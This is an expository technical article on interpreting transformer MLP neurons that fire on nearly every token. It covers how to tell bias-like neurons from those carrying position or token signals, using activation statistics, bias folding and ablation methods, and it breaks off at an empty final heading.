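# Neurons that fire on every token: telling bias-like computation from context signals and specific features

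## What it means for a neuron to fire on every token

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in some small models, single characters) and represents each token by a vector. It then revises these vectors layer by layer until the vector at each position encodes a probability for every possible next token. Small units called neurons do much of this revising. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually start by collecting the inputs that activate it. This works well for a neuron that responds only to the word "weather", or only to medical abstracts.

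Listing the inputs that trigger a neuron works badly when the neuron is active on nearly every token, because the list is then nearly the whole text. Such a neuron could be adding the same constant everywhere, in which case a bias term could replace it. It could also carry information in how strongly it fires, such as the position in the text or the current character. Telling these cases apart takes several tests, all of which depend on how firing is defined, and that definition is not obvious.

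### One neuron's contribution

The vector that the network revises at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer contains two blocks: attention, which moves information from one position to another, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles every position on its own. Both compute an update from the residual stream and add it back in. For the MLP, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the formula

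MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the residual stream vector after a normalisation step. In the GPT-2 medium architecture, which dates from 2019, x has 1,024 entries and each of the 24 layers has 4,096 neurons.

A single neuron owns one row of W_in, its input weight vector w_in. The dot product w_in · x, plus the neuron's own entry in b_in, gives the pre-activation z. The activation function σ turns z into the activation value a(x). The matching column of W_out is the output weight vector w_out, the direction in which the neuron changes the residual stream. Written out neuron by neuron, the formula becomes

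MLP(x) = b_out + a₁(x) w_out,₁ + a₂(x) w_out,₂ + …

so one neuron contributes a(x) w_out. Its direction is the same for every input, and anything the input can change about the contribution sits in the single number a(x).

Now suppose a(x) equals the same number c on every token. The contribution is then the fixed vector c w_out, and adding that vector to b_out would give an identical layer with one neuron fewer. When a(x) does vary, with average ā, the contribution still splits into two parts:

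a(x) w_out = ā w_out + (a(x) − ā) w_out

The constant part of the neuron's output could move into the bias term, but the part that varies across tokens could not, and we can't infer the size of the varying part from how often the neuron fires. Some models have no bias terms. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) mentions OLMo as an example. In these models, a constant neuron could in principle make up for the missing bias.

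### What counts as firing

A neuron's firing frequency is the share of tokens in a sample on which its activation is above zero, or above another stated threshold. A dense neuron, or always-active neuron, has a firing frequency close to 1. This definition is more clear-cut for some activation functions than for others.

Firing is simplest to define for neurons that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron that does not fire adds nothing to the residual stream. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) could treat "active" as meaning "nonzero" because they studied the OPT family of models, which use ReLU.

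GPT-2 and the Pythia models use a smooth relative of ReLU called the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, defined as σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The output is 2.996 at z = 3, 0.84 at z = 1, −0.16 at z = −1 and −0.004 at z = −3. It has the same sign as z, so counting activations above zero still makes sense, and Gurnee and colleagues count this way. But a neuron that never fires by this count can still affect the residual stream. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, so a neuron whose pre-activation stayed there on every token would have a firing frequency of zero while adding −0.17 w_out at every position. It would be grouped with dead neurons under the usual count, even though its contribution is constant, like a bias.

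Gated units have largely displaced both functions in large models. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on skipping unneeded computation in these layers, the most widely adopted variant is still SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use. A SwiGLU neuron has two input weight vectors, and Gerstner and Schütze write its activation as

a(x) = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve shaped much like GELU whose lowest value is about −0.28. The first factor is the gate and the second is the value. Four invented inputs show what this does to the idea of firing:

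| Gate input | Value | Activation | Gate above zero? | Activation above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | yes | yes |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | yes | no |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | no | yes |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | no | no |

Both columns on the right are defensible definitions, but they agree on only two of the four rows. The gate seems to be the popular choice. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a LLaMA neuron as active when the gate's output alone exceeds zero, and *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) also tests the output of the activation function, in Llama 3.1-70B and other models. Neither test uses the value, so a neuron that adds w_out on half the tokens and subtracts it on the other half can count as always active. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead describes a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For neuron 9333 of layer 27, positive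 activations go with tokens that refer to groups or entities, and negative ones go with the tokens "and" or "will".

The sign of a gated activation is also partly arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The flip also reverses the sign of every activation, so a gated neuron whose activation is above zero on 100% of tokens becomes one whose activation is above zero on 0% of them, although the model computes the same function. For gated neurons, the share of activations above zero is therefore close to meaningless unless the study also reports the share below zero.

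Thresholds above zero have a related weakness, even for ReLU. Take a ReLU neuron, double its w_in and its input bias, and halve its w_out. The contribution to the residual stream is the same as before, yet every activation value has doubled, so the neuron may clear a threshold of 0.1 on many more tokens than it used to. Zero is the only threshold that this rescaling leaves alone. A reported frequency therefore needs three things next to it: which quantity the researchers measured, what threshold they used, and on what text. (Work on sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite activations as sums of learned directions, uses yet another cut-off for the word "dense".)

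One way to avoid the problem is to drop the per-neuron threshold. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the largest entries of an activation vector until their absolute values make up a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. It then looks for the highest share of zeros at which the model retains at least 99% of its performance, testing Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5. This measures how many activations a model can do without on a typical token, which is useful for speeding models up. But it is a statistic of whole layers and does not show whether a particular neuron is always among those kept.

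### Three neurons with the same frequency

Even a perfectly measured frequency leaves the main question open. Imagine a small model that handles texts of four characters, in which only the characters e and t occur, each equally often at every position. Three invented neurons fire on every token:

| Neuron | Activation | Firing frequency | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.75 on every token | 1 | 1.75 | 0 |
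| B | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 at positions 1 to 4 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.3125 |
| C | 3.0 on e, 0.5 on t | 1 | 1.75 | 1.5625 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. B is 0.75 from its mean at the two outer positions and 0.25 from it at the two inner ones, so its variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 2 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.3125. C is always 1.25 from its mean, so its variance is 1.25² = 1.5625.

Neuron A is bias-like because it always contributes the same vector, so a bias term could replace it with no loss. Neuron B carries a position signal, since its activation depends only on how many tokens have come before. Neuron C carries a character-specific feature. It is on for both characters, but the strength of its activation is enough for a later layer to distinguish them. If the characters were replaced with topics, C would be a topic neuron. Someone who looked only at frequencies and means could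 not tell A, B and C apart.

There is a further account, which concerns the form of the computation and not its subject. If a ReLU neuron has a positive pre-activation on every token, the ReLU never cuts anything off, so a(x) = w_in · x + b_in throughout. The neuron's contribution is then

(w_in · x) w_out + b_in w_out

which is a linear function of the residual stream plus a constant. The neuron passes on whatever lies along w_in and re-emits it along w_out. For GELU the same holds approximately, as long as z stays well above zero: at z = 3 the output falls short of z by 0.004, but at z = 0.5 the output is only 0.35. This linear account can overlap with the others. B and C could both be linear neurons, if the residual stream already holds position or character identity along some direction. The two descriptions then answer different questions about the same unit.

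Variance separates A from B and C, but it doesn't show what makes a neuron's activation vary. A neuron that took the value 1.19 in cookery texts and 2.31 in legal ones, equally often, would have the same variance as B to two decimal places, even though its activation didn't depend on position. B's average activation differs between positions but not between characters, and the reverse is true of C. Variance also depends on the scale of the weights. The rescaling from the previous section, which doubles w_in and halves w_out, multiplies a ReLU neuron's variance by four without changing the model's output. Variance times the squared length of w_out is a fairer basis for comparing neurons because it measures how much their contributions vary. Ablation can test whether later layers use that variation, by overwriting the neuron's activation and measuring how much worse the model performs.

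### Measured frequencies

Most neurons in trained ReLU transformers are far from always active. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base, which has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers with 3,072 neurons in each. Before training, about half of all activations were nonzero, as expected when random weights make z positive as often as negative. After training, an average of 2.7% were nonzero, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. The drop does not require meaningful data. When they trained a vision transformer on random labels, every layer still ended up with fewer than 10% of its activations nonzero.

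An average of this kind limits how many neurons can be dense. If a model's neurons fire on 2.7% of tokens on average, at most 2.7% of them can fire on every token, and that many only if the others never fire. Li and colleagues checked for this arrangement by running 800 text examples, or 409,600 tokens, through a pretrained T5-Base model and measuring how often each neuron in the first encoder layer fired. A few neurons fired on around 50% of tokens, and about 93.5% fired on less than 10%. Every neuron fired at least once, the rarest on roughly 0.001% of tokens, or about four in this sample. Li and colleagues describe the other layers as qualitatively similar. By this count, fully dense neurons look rare or absent in T5.

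In other models, how often neurons fire depends heavily on depth. Voita and colleagues recorded activations in OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia text, forum posts, code, legal documents and other material. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and the layers with the most of them were also those whose remaining neurons fired most rarely. Larger models had more dead neurons. They suggest that early layers detect shallow patterns such as particular words, which are few enough for each to have its own neuron, whereas later layers have to spread many more concepts over the neurons available. This is plausible, but their frequency data alone cannot establish it.

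Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, found nearly the opposite of the pattern in OPT, where dense neurons seem to belong in the later layers. Their main model is shallow and very wide, with six layers of 32,768 ReLU units each. They counted the units active on an average token and those active anywhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens. For each unit that fired at least once in a 512-token sequence, they also measured the share of that sequence's tokens on which it fired.

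| Layer | Active on an average token | Active somewhere in a batch | Share of tokens, median unit in use | Share of tokens, 90th-percentile unit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 13.5% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 1.7% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 1.6% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 0.6% | 6.9% |

The first layer is unusual because a sequence activates few of its units, but many of those fire on almost every token. A sequence activates about 12.2% of the layer's units, or roughly 4,000, and a tenth of these, some 400, fire on at least 94.6% of the tokens. About 1,340 units, or 4.1% of the layer, are active on any one token, so the near-constant units make up more than a quarter of the active ones. The 4.1% average alone would make this layer look like one of the sparser ones.

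These 400 units may not all be dense neurons, because the percentages are measured within a single sequence, and a unit could fire throughout one text and be silent in the next. The other counts make this unlikely as a general pattern, since one sequence already activates about 92% of the first-layer units that the whole batch activates, but the table doesn't rule it out.

In the first training batch, 97.0% of the first layer's units were active. Training switched off 83.8% of the layer's units and switched on only 0.05%. In the last layer, 87.5% were active initially, and training switched on another 12.2% and switched off 3.8%. Few units became inactive in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, which is evidence against the common view that neurons die by accident after one oversized update. As the first layer lost units, those that stayed active fired on a growing share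 of each sequence, whereas in every other layer that share fell. Wild and Anderson hypothesize that the first layer comes closer to a scheme in which units are on for most tokens and the information lies in their continuous values, but they did not test what any individual unit encodes. Neurons B and C fit this scheme. The numbers also depend on the training recipe. At a peak learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.003, the first layer used 37.4% of its units per batch instead of 13.3%.

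Gurnee and colleagues plotted firing frequency for the neurons of three GELU models, GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, and here too the neurons with very high frequency were mostly in the first quarter of the network's depth. Almost all of them had input and output weight vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, which is a first hint in favour of the linear account. Few had a counterpart with a closely matching activation pattern in copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights. The study lists all this among its unexplained observations and gives no count.

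There seems to be no published count of neurons that fire on nearly every token in models from 2025 and 2026. Recent papers instead report sparsity across whole layers, mostly because it saves memory or computing time. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured it in two models that use the square of ReLU, which has exact zeros like ReLU itself. Nemotron-H-8B, a pretrained model that mixes attention with other kinds of layer, had 92.73% zeros on average over 256 batches, and no batch fell below 91.76%. A 162-million-parameter transformer went from about 50% zeros to 82% during training, much as T5 had. By the ceiling argument, at most about 7% of Nemotron-H's neurons can be dense. The small variation between batches doesn't lower that limit, because a fixed set of always-active neurons and a constantly changing set would produce the same average.

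SwiGLU neurons produce no zeros to count unless the model is changed to create them. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the smooth gate function was not sparse, and that fine-tuning with ReLU brought the share of zeros to about 80%. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) put a ReLU in the gate and added a small penalty on activation size, which raised sparsity above 99% with little loss in performance. They also found that the highest number of active neurons on any token was often orders of magnitude above the average. Because the designers of these models made them sparse on purpose, the results give little evidence of how common dense neurons are in ordinary models.

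*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of "keystone neurons", comes closest to a recent count. The researchers gave models four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks, and kept the units whose average absolute activation ranked near the top on all four. They then selected the smallest top-ranked groups whose removal made the model collapse. This left 30 of 1,245,184 units in Llama 3.1-8B, and well under 0.2% in most of the other models. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1-8B, the 90 selected units had high average activation and varied little from token to token relative to that average. They resemble a population of neuron A's, but freezing all 90 at their average activation reduced accuracy to zero, just as switching them off did, so the small remaining variation evidently mattered. The comparison with dense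 MLP neurons is limited because the researchers counted any channel of any linear projection as a "neuron", including those in attention, and selected units by activation strength and the damage from removing them, without measuring how often they fired.

### How the sample can mislead

In many models, the first token of a text is a special start token, and neurons' activations on it can be very different from their activations on other tokens. Voita and colleagues excluded it from their search for token-detecting neurons because, for many neurons, it accounted for most of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to it. In a 512-token text, the first token can change a neuron's firing frequency by only about 0.2 percentage points, but it can change the variance much more. If neuron A takes the value 50 on the start token and 1.75 on the other 511, its mean rises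 only to 1.84, but its variance rises from 0 to about 4.5, nearly three times that of neuron C. A perfectly bias-like neuron then looks like the most informative of the three. Computing every statistic without the first token, and reporting that token's value separately, avoids this problem.

Short or uniform text causes the reverse error. Neuron B will be at 2.5 every time if activations are recorded only at the last token of four-character prompts, and neuron C will stay at 3.0 if the sample contains only the letter e. Real data have a milder form of the same problem. In layer 4 of Wild and Anderson's model, a single 512-token sequence engaged 50.7% of the units and a batch of 16 sequences engaged 86.1%, so one text gives a poor picture of what the layer's neurons can do. A sample meant to show that a neuron is constant should cover long contexts and several kinds of text, including code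 and mathematics.

Finally, there is the question of how much a perfect record proves. Suppose a neuron fires on all n tokens of a sample, and let q be the true share of tokens on which it does not fire. If the tokens are independent draws, the chance of seeing no miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. Values of q for which this chance is below 5% are hard to believe, so the 95% upper limit solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n gives

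q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A neuron that fires on every token in a sample of a thousand could still fail to fire on 0.3% of all tokens. A rare character or an unusual kind of formatting can account for less than 0.3% of tokens, and a neuron that switches off only on those tokens would be far more interesting than you would guess from its frequency of 0.997.

Tokens from one text share a topic, a language and a style, so they are not independent, which weakens the bound further. If they were independent, the 409,600-token sample that Li and colleagues used would give a bound of about 7 in a million. In the worst case, all tokens of a text behave alike, so the effective sample is the 800 texts and the bound is nearly 0.4%. For most neurons, the right bound is probably between these two, and counting the texts with at least one miss, as well as the missed tokens, gives a rough idea of where.

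The same arithmetic explains why figures for dead neurons, which never fire, are hard to compare. Voita and colleagues called a neuron dead if it stayed silent for 20 million tokens, while Wild and Anderson worked with batches of 8,192. *Stochastic activations* uses the weights alone, and counts a neuron as dead if its row of the weight matrix has less than a thousandth of the average length. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a small model built for interpretability research, reinitialises any neuron that fires less often than once in 200,000 tokens (a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶). A neuron exactly at that limit would fire about 100 times in 20 million tokens, but would stay silent in about 96% of batches of 8,192.

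## Testing whether a bias term could replace the neuron

If a neuron fires on nearly every token in a large and varied sample, the simplest explanation to check is that it supplies a constant, which a bias term could replace. Part of this check needs only the weights and recorded activations, and the rest requires running the model with the neuron's activation overwritten.

### Folding the neuron into the bias

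A neuron's contribution is the constant vector ā w_out plus a deviation, (a(x) − ā) w_out. Folding the neuron means adding ā w_out to b_out and deleting the neuron, which drops the deviation. If the architecture has no b_out, folding requires adding one. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a paper on decomposing networks into simpler parts, does the reverse and turns all of a network's biases into weights. It adds an entry that always equals 1 to each layer's input and stores each bias as the weights on that entry. A neuron with constant activation c works like such an entry and contributes a bias of c w_out.

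Suppose someone overwrites the activation with any constant c. The error at one token is (a(x) − c) w_out, and its mean squared length is

E‖(a(x) − c) w_out‖² = [Var(a) + (ā − c)²] ‖w_out‖²

because the deviation a(x) − ā averages zero, so the cross term drops out. The error is smallest at c = ā, where it equals Var(a) ‖w_out‖². For the three invented neurons A (constant), B (position) and C (character), with output weights of length 1, that leaves 0, 0.3125 and 1.5625.

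B's typical error is 0.56, the square root of 0.3125, and its importance depends on the vector it disturbs. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured the residual stream of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and found an average length of 25.9 at layer 2 and 131.9 at layer 28. B's error would be about 2% of that length at layer 2 and 0.4% at layer 28. But relative size is a poor predictor of damage because the error's direction also matters. When Tuomi added noise to the stream, noise along the average residual vector disturbed the predictions 8 to 42 times as much as noise of equal energy along a random direction. A small squared error therefore makes the replacement plausible but isn't enough to show that it would work.

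Errors can also add up when folding several neurons at once. The total error is the sum of Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) (w_out,ᵢ · w_out,ⱼ) over all pairs, including each neuron with itself. If 90 neurons have equal variances and the same output vector, their joint error is 90 times that of one neuron when they vary independently and 8,100 times when they rise and fall together. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1-8B lost all its accuracy when Ji and colleagues froze 90 steady units at their averages, though they did not report how the units covaried.

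### Where a steady activation comes from

Let μ be the average of the normalised residual stream vector x over many tokens. Writing b_in for the neuron's own input bias, its pre-activation is

z = b_in + w_in · μ + w_in · (x − μ)

The sum b_in + w_in · μ, or the resting pre-activation, is the same for every token. The remaining term averages zero. If it is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, the neuron's firing frequency is Φ((b_in + w_in · μ) / s). With a resting pre-activation of 3, the neuron fires on 97.7% of tokens for s = 1.5 and 99.87% for s = 1, while for s = 0.5 it fails to fire on about one token in a billion. Even at s = 1, a ReLU neuron's activation has a variance of about 1, so the neuron is dense but far from constant.

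A resting pre-activation of 3 can come from an input bias of 3 or from input weights that point partly along μ. The second also works in models without bias parameters. Recorded activations do not show which source a neuron uses, but comparing b_in with w_in · μ does, and both are easy to compute. For a gated neuron to act like a bias, both w_gate · x and w_in · x must be steady.

Tuomi's results suggest that trained networks mostly rely on the average vector. In the middle layers of Phi-2, w_in · μ was 48 to 56 times as large as the bias parameter, and it supplied most of the resting pre-activation for more than 99.9% of neurons. The pattern held in every GELU and SwiGLU family in a scan of eight models, the newest of which were Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2. OPT was the exception, because a bias in its normalisation step cancels the average vector. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Tuomi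 ran most of the interventions on Phi-2 alone.

In nearly all these neurons, however, the coupling to μ is negative and keeps the neuron off. The median resting pre-activation in Phi-2 was −1.57 at layer 6 and −1.19 at layer 28, and the median firing frequency in a sample of 400 neurons was 0.076. When Tuomi removed the stream's component along the average vector at layer 10, the share of activations above 0.5 rose about ninefold, from a base of 1.05%. A dense neuron that relied on this coupling would need it to be positive, and removing the component should then reduce the neuron's activation, which is easy to check on any one neuron.

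The average vector is also constant only within one kind of text. Averages from two halves of Tuomi's prose documents had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, but the similarity between prose and code averages was only 0.76 to 0.84. If a neuron's input weights pointed exactly along the prose average and its resting pre-activation on prose was 3, it would rest at about 2.3 to 2.5 on code, assuming that the two averages are equally long. A bias estimated from prose alone would therefore be 0.5 to 0.7 too high on code.

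Text that consists of a single repeated token removes almost all of the shared vector, so it can help test whether a neuron's resting input comes from that vector or from a bias. At layer 8 of Phi-2, such text reduced the component along the average from 6.8 to 0.9. A neuron that gets its resting input of 3 from μ would drop to about 0.4 there, provided its weights have no component along whatever replaces the average. A neuron with an input bias of 3 would still receive that 3. The text has to be extremely repetitive, because random sequences of just four distinct tokens restored the normal state.

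### Why training might produce such neurons

Dense neurons might arise because a network without bias parameters still needs constants. The nearest test of this idea concerns attention. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) links a few enormous entries in the residual stream to attention's lack of a constant term. When the researchers gave each attention head in GPT-2 a learned key and value that do not depend on the text, the enormous entries did not form. The equivalent test for MLP neurons would be to train one architecture with and without MLP biases and count the dense neurons in each. Missing biases can't be the whole explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues found dense neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, which both have MLP biases.

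*JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a theory of how attention and MLP weights develop together, includes a derivation that helps explain why a network might not use its bias parameters. Let g be the training signal at the neuron's output and σ′ the slope of its activation function. An explicit input bias would change at the rate E[g σ′], and the input weights change at the rate E[g σ′ x]. If one component of x equals 1 on every input, its weight also changes at the rate E[g σ′], as a bias would. In the paper's simplified one-layer model, which has no bias parameters, that component is the embedding of the current token. The weights therefore acquire an "implicit bias" for each current token.

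This implicit bias does not by itself explain dense neurons. In the case Tian and colleagues solve, with ReLU and one cluster of inputs on each side of the decision, the bias usually settles at a negative value, so it acts as a threshold that the context has to overcome before the neuron fires. The derivation shows that input weights can store a constant, but not why that constant would be positive across all tokens.

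The same argument extends to the average vector. Since E[g σ′ x] = E[g σ′] μ + Cov(g σ′, x), the first term changes w_in · μ at the rate E[g σ′] ‖μ‖², which is ‖μ‖² times as fast as an explicit bias would change. Tuomi found that ‖μ‖ was about 7 in the middle of Phi-2, so the factor would be about 49, close to the measured 48 to 56. The match may be a coincidence, since the argument assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train large models with Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately.

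Weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every training step, could also favor a neuron over a bias. If we treat it as a penalty on squared length, storing a constant output vector of length V in b_out adds a penalty of V². A ReLU neuron with input weights of length p along μ and output weights of length q produces a constant of length ‖μ‖pq, with a penalty of p² + q². For a constant of length V, this penalty is smallest when p = q = √(V/‖μ‖), where it equals 2V/‖μ‖. The neuron therefore has a smaller penalty than the bias whenever V > 2/‖μ‖, or about 0.29 when ‖μ‖ is 7. If the training recipe exempts biases from weight decay, b_out has no penalty and the bias is favored instead. This calculation only compares penalties, and showing that training responds to them would require comparing dense-neuron counts at different decay settings.

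Dense neurons could also be left over from the start of training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) examined randomly initialised networks made only of MLP blocks, and found that the representations of different texts became more similar with each block. According to the paper, this happens because the activation function is asymmetric. GELU's outputs are positive on average, so each neuron adds, on average, a positive multiple of its w_out, and the sum contains a vector common to all texts. Some neurons' random input weights will happen to point along this vector.

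Tuomi's measurements on a randomly initialised copy of Phi-2 allow a rough estimate of how many neurons are dense before training. The average vector's length was 0.54 of the stream's typical length at layer 2, rising to 0.78 at layer 28. If the stream varies about equally in all directions and this fraction is r, the ratio of resting pre-activation to s varies between neurons with a standard deviation of r/√(1 − r²). A neuron needs a ratio of 2 to fire on 97.7% of tokens, which about 5% of neurons would reach at layer 28 but only 0.1% at layer 2. Untrained networks should therefore contain dense neurons, mostly in late layers. In the trained models that Gurnee and colleagues plotted, dense neurons were mostly in the first quarter of layers. Neurons left over from initialisation can't alone explain that pattern, although some dense neurons could still have survived from the start. Checking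 this would require following the same neurons through training.

### Overwriting the neuron

The statistics so far describe how much a neuron varies, and ablation tests whether the variation matters. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the damage as the average divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They compare several ways of overwriting a component with a value that carries no information about the current input. For a single neuron, each implies a particular squared error in the residual stream:

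| Method | Replacement for a(x) | Squared error, in units of ‖w_out‖² | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Var(a) + ā² | 3.06 | 3.38 | 4.63 |
| Mean ablation | ā | Var(a) | 0 | 0.31 | 1.56 |
| Resampling | the activation on another, random input | 2 Var(a) | 0 | 0.63 | 3.13 |
| Optimal ablation | the constant with the lowest expected damage | at least Var(a) | 0 | at least 0.31 | at least 1.56 |

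Resampling doubles the variance because the replacement varies as much as the original and independently of it. Optimal ablation can have a larger squared error than mean ablation because it minimises the damage to the predictions, and a smaller change in the residual stream does not always do less damage.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an overwritten value can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or end up in a state that never occurred in training. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information is missing, the sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If the component takes its value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to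 the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

Zero and mean ablation both give the neuron one value on every token, so they delete the same information and differ only in the constant vector they leave behind. If zero ablation harms the model and mean ablation does not, the harm must come from the wrong constant, and a bias term could supply the right one. Tuomi's results suggest how a wrong constant causes harm. The average vector that keeps later neurons off is partly a sum of the averages that earlier layers write, including each neuron's ā w_out. Zeroing a dense neuron removes its share of that vector and can shift the resting pre-activations of many later neurons, whereas mean ablation leaves that share in place.

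If neither ablation does harm, the neuron is unimportant on this text or other components make up for its loss. If both do harm, the variation matters or the mean is a bad choice of constant. The mean could be a bad choice for neuron C, for example, because its mean of 1.75 lies halfway between its two actual values, 3.0 and 0.5, and never occurs on any token. A later layer may therefore respond to it unusually.

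Optimal ablation addresses this problem by fixing the component at the constant c that minimizes the expected damage, D(c). Any replacement method that ignores the input, even a random one such as resampling, causes expected damage equal to the average of D(c) over the values it uses, which cannot be lower than the minimum. The component's mean is the optimal constant if the later computation is linear and the damage is a squared distance, but neither condition holds exactly in a transformer.

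For large components, Li and Janson search for the optimal constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same approach with up to 1,000 training steps and stops early if the loss on held-out data has not improved for 150 steps. A single neuron needs only a one-dimensional search, so trying a few dozen constants between its lowest and highest activation is enough. The search should use different text from the final measurement.

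The difference between methods can be large. In GPT-2 small, Li and Janson ablated 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, one at a time, on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage under zero ablation was therefore spoofing, so harm under zero ablation alone is weak evidence that a component supplies information. These figures come from whole components in a 2019 model on one narrow task, so they don't give a correction factor for dense neurons in newer models.

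It is tempting to divide the harm under zero ablation by the harm under mean ablation and call a neuron bias-like if the ratio is high. For small changes the damage grows roughly with the squared error, so the ratio is about

1 + ā² / Var(a)

This ratio is 10.8 for B and 3.0 for C. By this measure B looks far more like a bias, but only because its variance is smaller relative to its mean. If you added 10 to B's activation everywhere and subtracted 10 w_out from b_out, the layer would compute the same function and the mean-ablation harm would not change, but the ratio would rise to about 443. The absolute size of that harm is therefore the relevant measure of whether a bias could replace the neuron.

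### Harm that an average hides

A bias term may be unable to replace a neuron even when mean ablation barely raises the average loss. Suppose a neuron is constant on 999 tokens in 1,000 and drops to zero on a rare formatting mark, where mean ablation raises the loss by 2 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The average increase is 0.002 nats, about 0.1% of the loss of a model like Mistral 7B, which most experimenters would ignore. But on that mark, the probability the model gives the right continuation falls to about 14% (e⁻²) of its former value.

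Removing a shared signal can have equally uneven effects. When Tuomi removed the average vector at layer 16 of Phi-2, the loss rose by 0.49 nats overall, but by 0.94 at positions where the model had been uncertain and only 0.04 where it had been confident. In a sample of mostly easy continuations, removing the vector would have appeared to have almost no effect.

Averaging the loss on the true next token can also hide an effect, because increases and decreases cancel. When Tuomi removed the average vector from a window of eight positions at layer 6, predictions 32 tokens later were still changed, by 54 times as much as under a control of equal size, but the probability of the true token rose about as often as it fell. Li and Janson measure divergence from the original predictions, which is never negative, so improvements cannot offset damage.

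Mean ablation changes nothing at a token where the activation already equals ā, so any harm must start at tokens where the activation differs, though attention can carry the effect to later positions. Sorting tokens by |a(x) − ā| and measuring the divergence separately for the top 0.1% and the top 1% reveals rare harm, as does breaking the results down by kind of text. If a neuron fails this test, replacing its activation with an average for each position or character can then show what the variation encodes.

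### Baselines other than zero and the mean

A neuron's default activation can differ from its mean. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, a July 2024 workshop paper by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, proposes that each neuron has a baseline value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and departs from that value when something relevant appears. They estimate the baseline as the most common activation, by sorting activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one. In a dense neuron, outliers can pull the mean noticeably away from this baseline. If a neuron is at 1.75 on 99% of tokens and at 50 on the rest, its most common activation is 1.75, but its mean is 2.23, a value it never takes.

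They tested this "peak ablation" on randomly chosen neurons in four models, using 100,000 tokens of text for the language models and 1,000 images for the vision model. With half of the neurons ablated, the loss of the two models that generate text was:

| Method | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 |
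| Resampling (three variants) | 4.26 to 4.89 | 4.52 to 5.88 |

Peak ablation did the least damage here, but only slightly less than mean ablation, and the spread across random selections was as high as 0.14 for mean ablation in OPT. In the vision model, peak, mean and zero ablation were statistically indistinguishable. With 90% of neurons ablated, Mistral did slightly better with zero ablation (6.75) than with mean ablation (6.87).

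These results only partly apply to dense MLP neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues studied the channels inside attention heads, which have no activation function and mostly vary symmetrically around zero. The mean and peak of these channels are therefore almost zero, so the small gaps between the methods are unsurprising. A dense MLP neuron's default is far from zero by definition, so the gap between zero ablation and the other methods should be much wider. Their resampling is also harsher than Li and Janson's because they took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or generated text, and some of the damage probably comes from how unnatural that text is.

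### How the baseline changes a neuron's attribution

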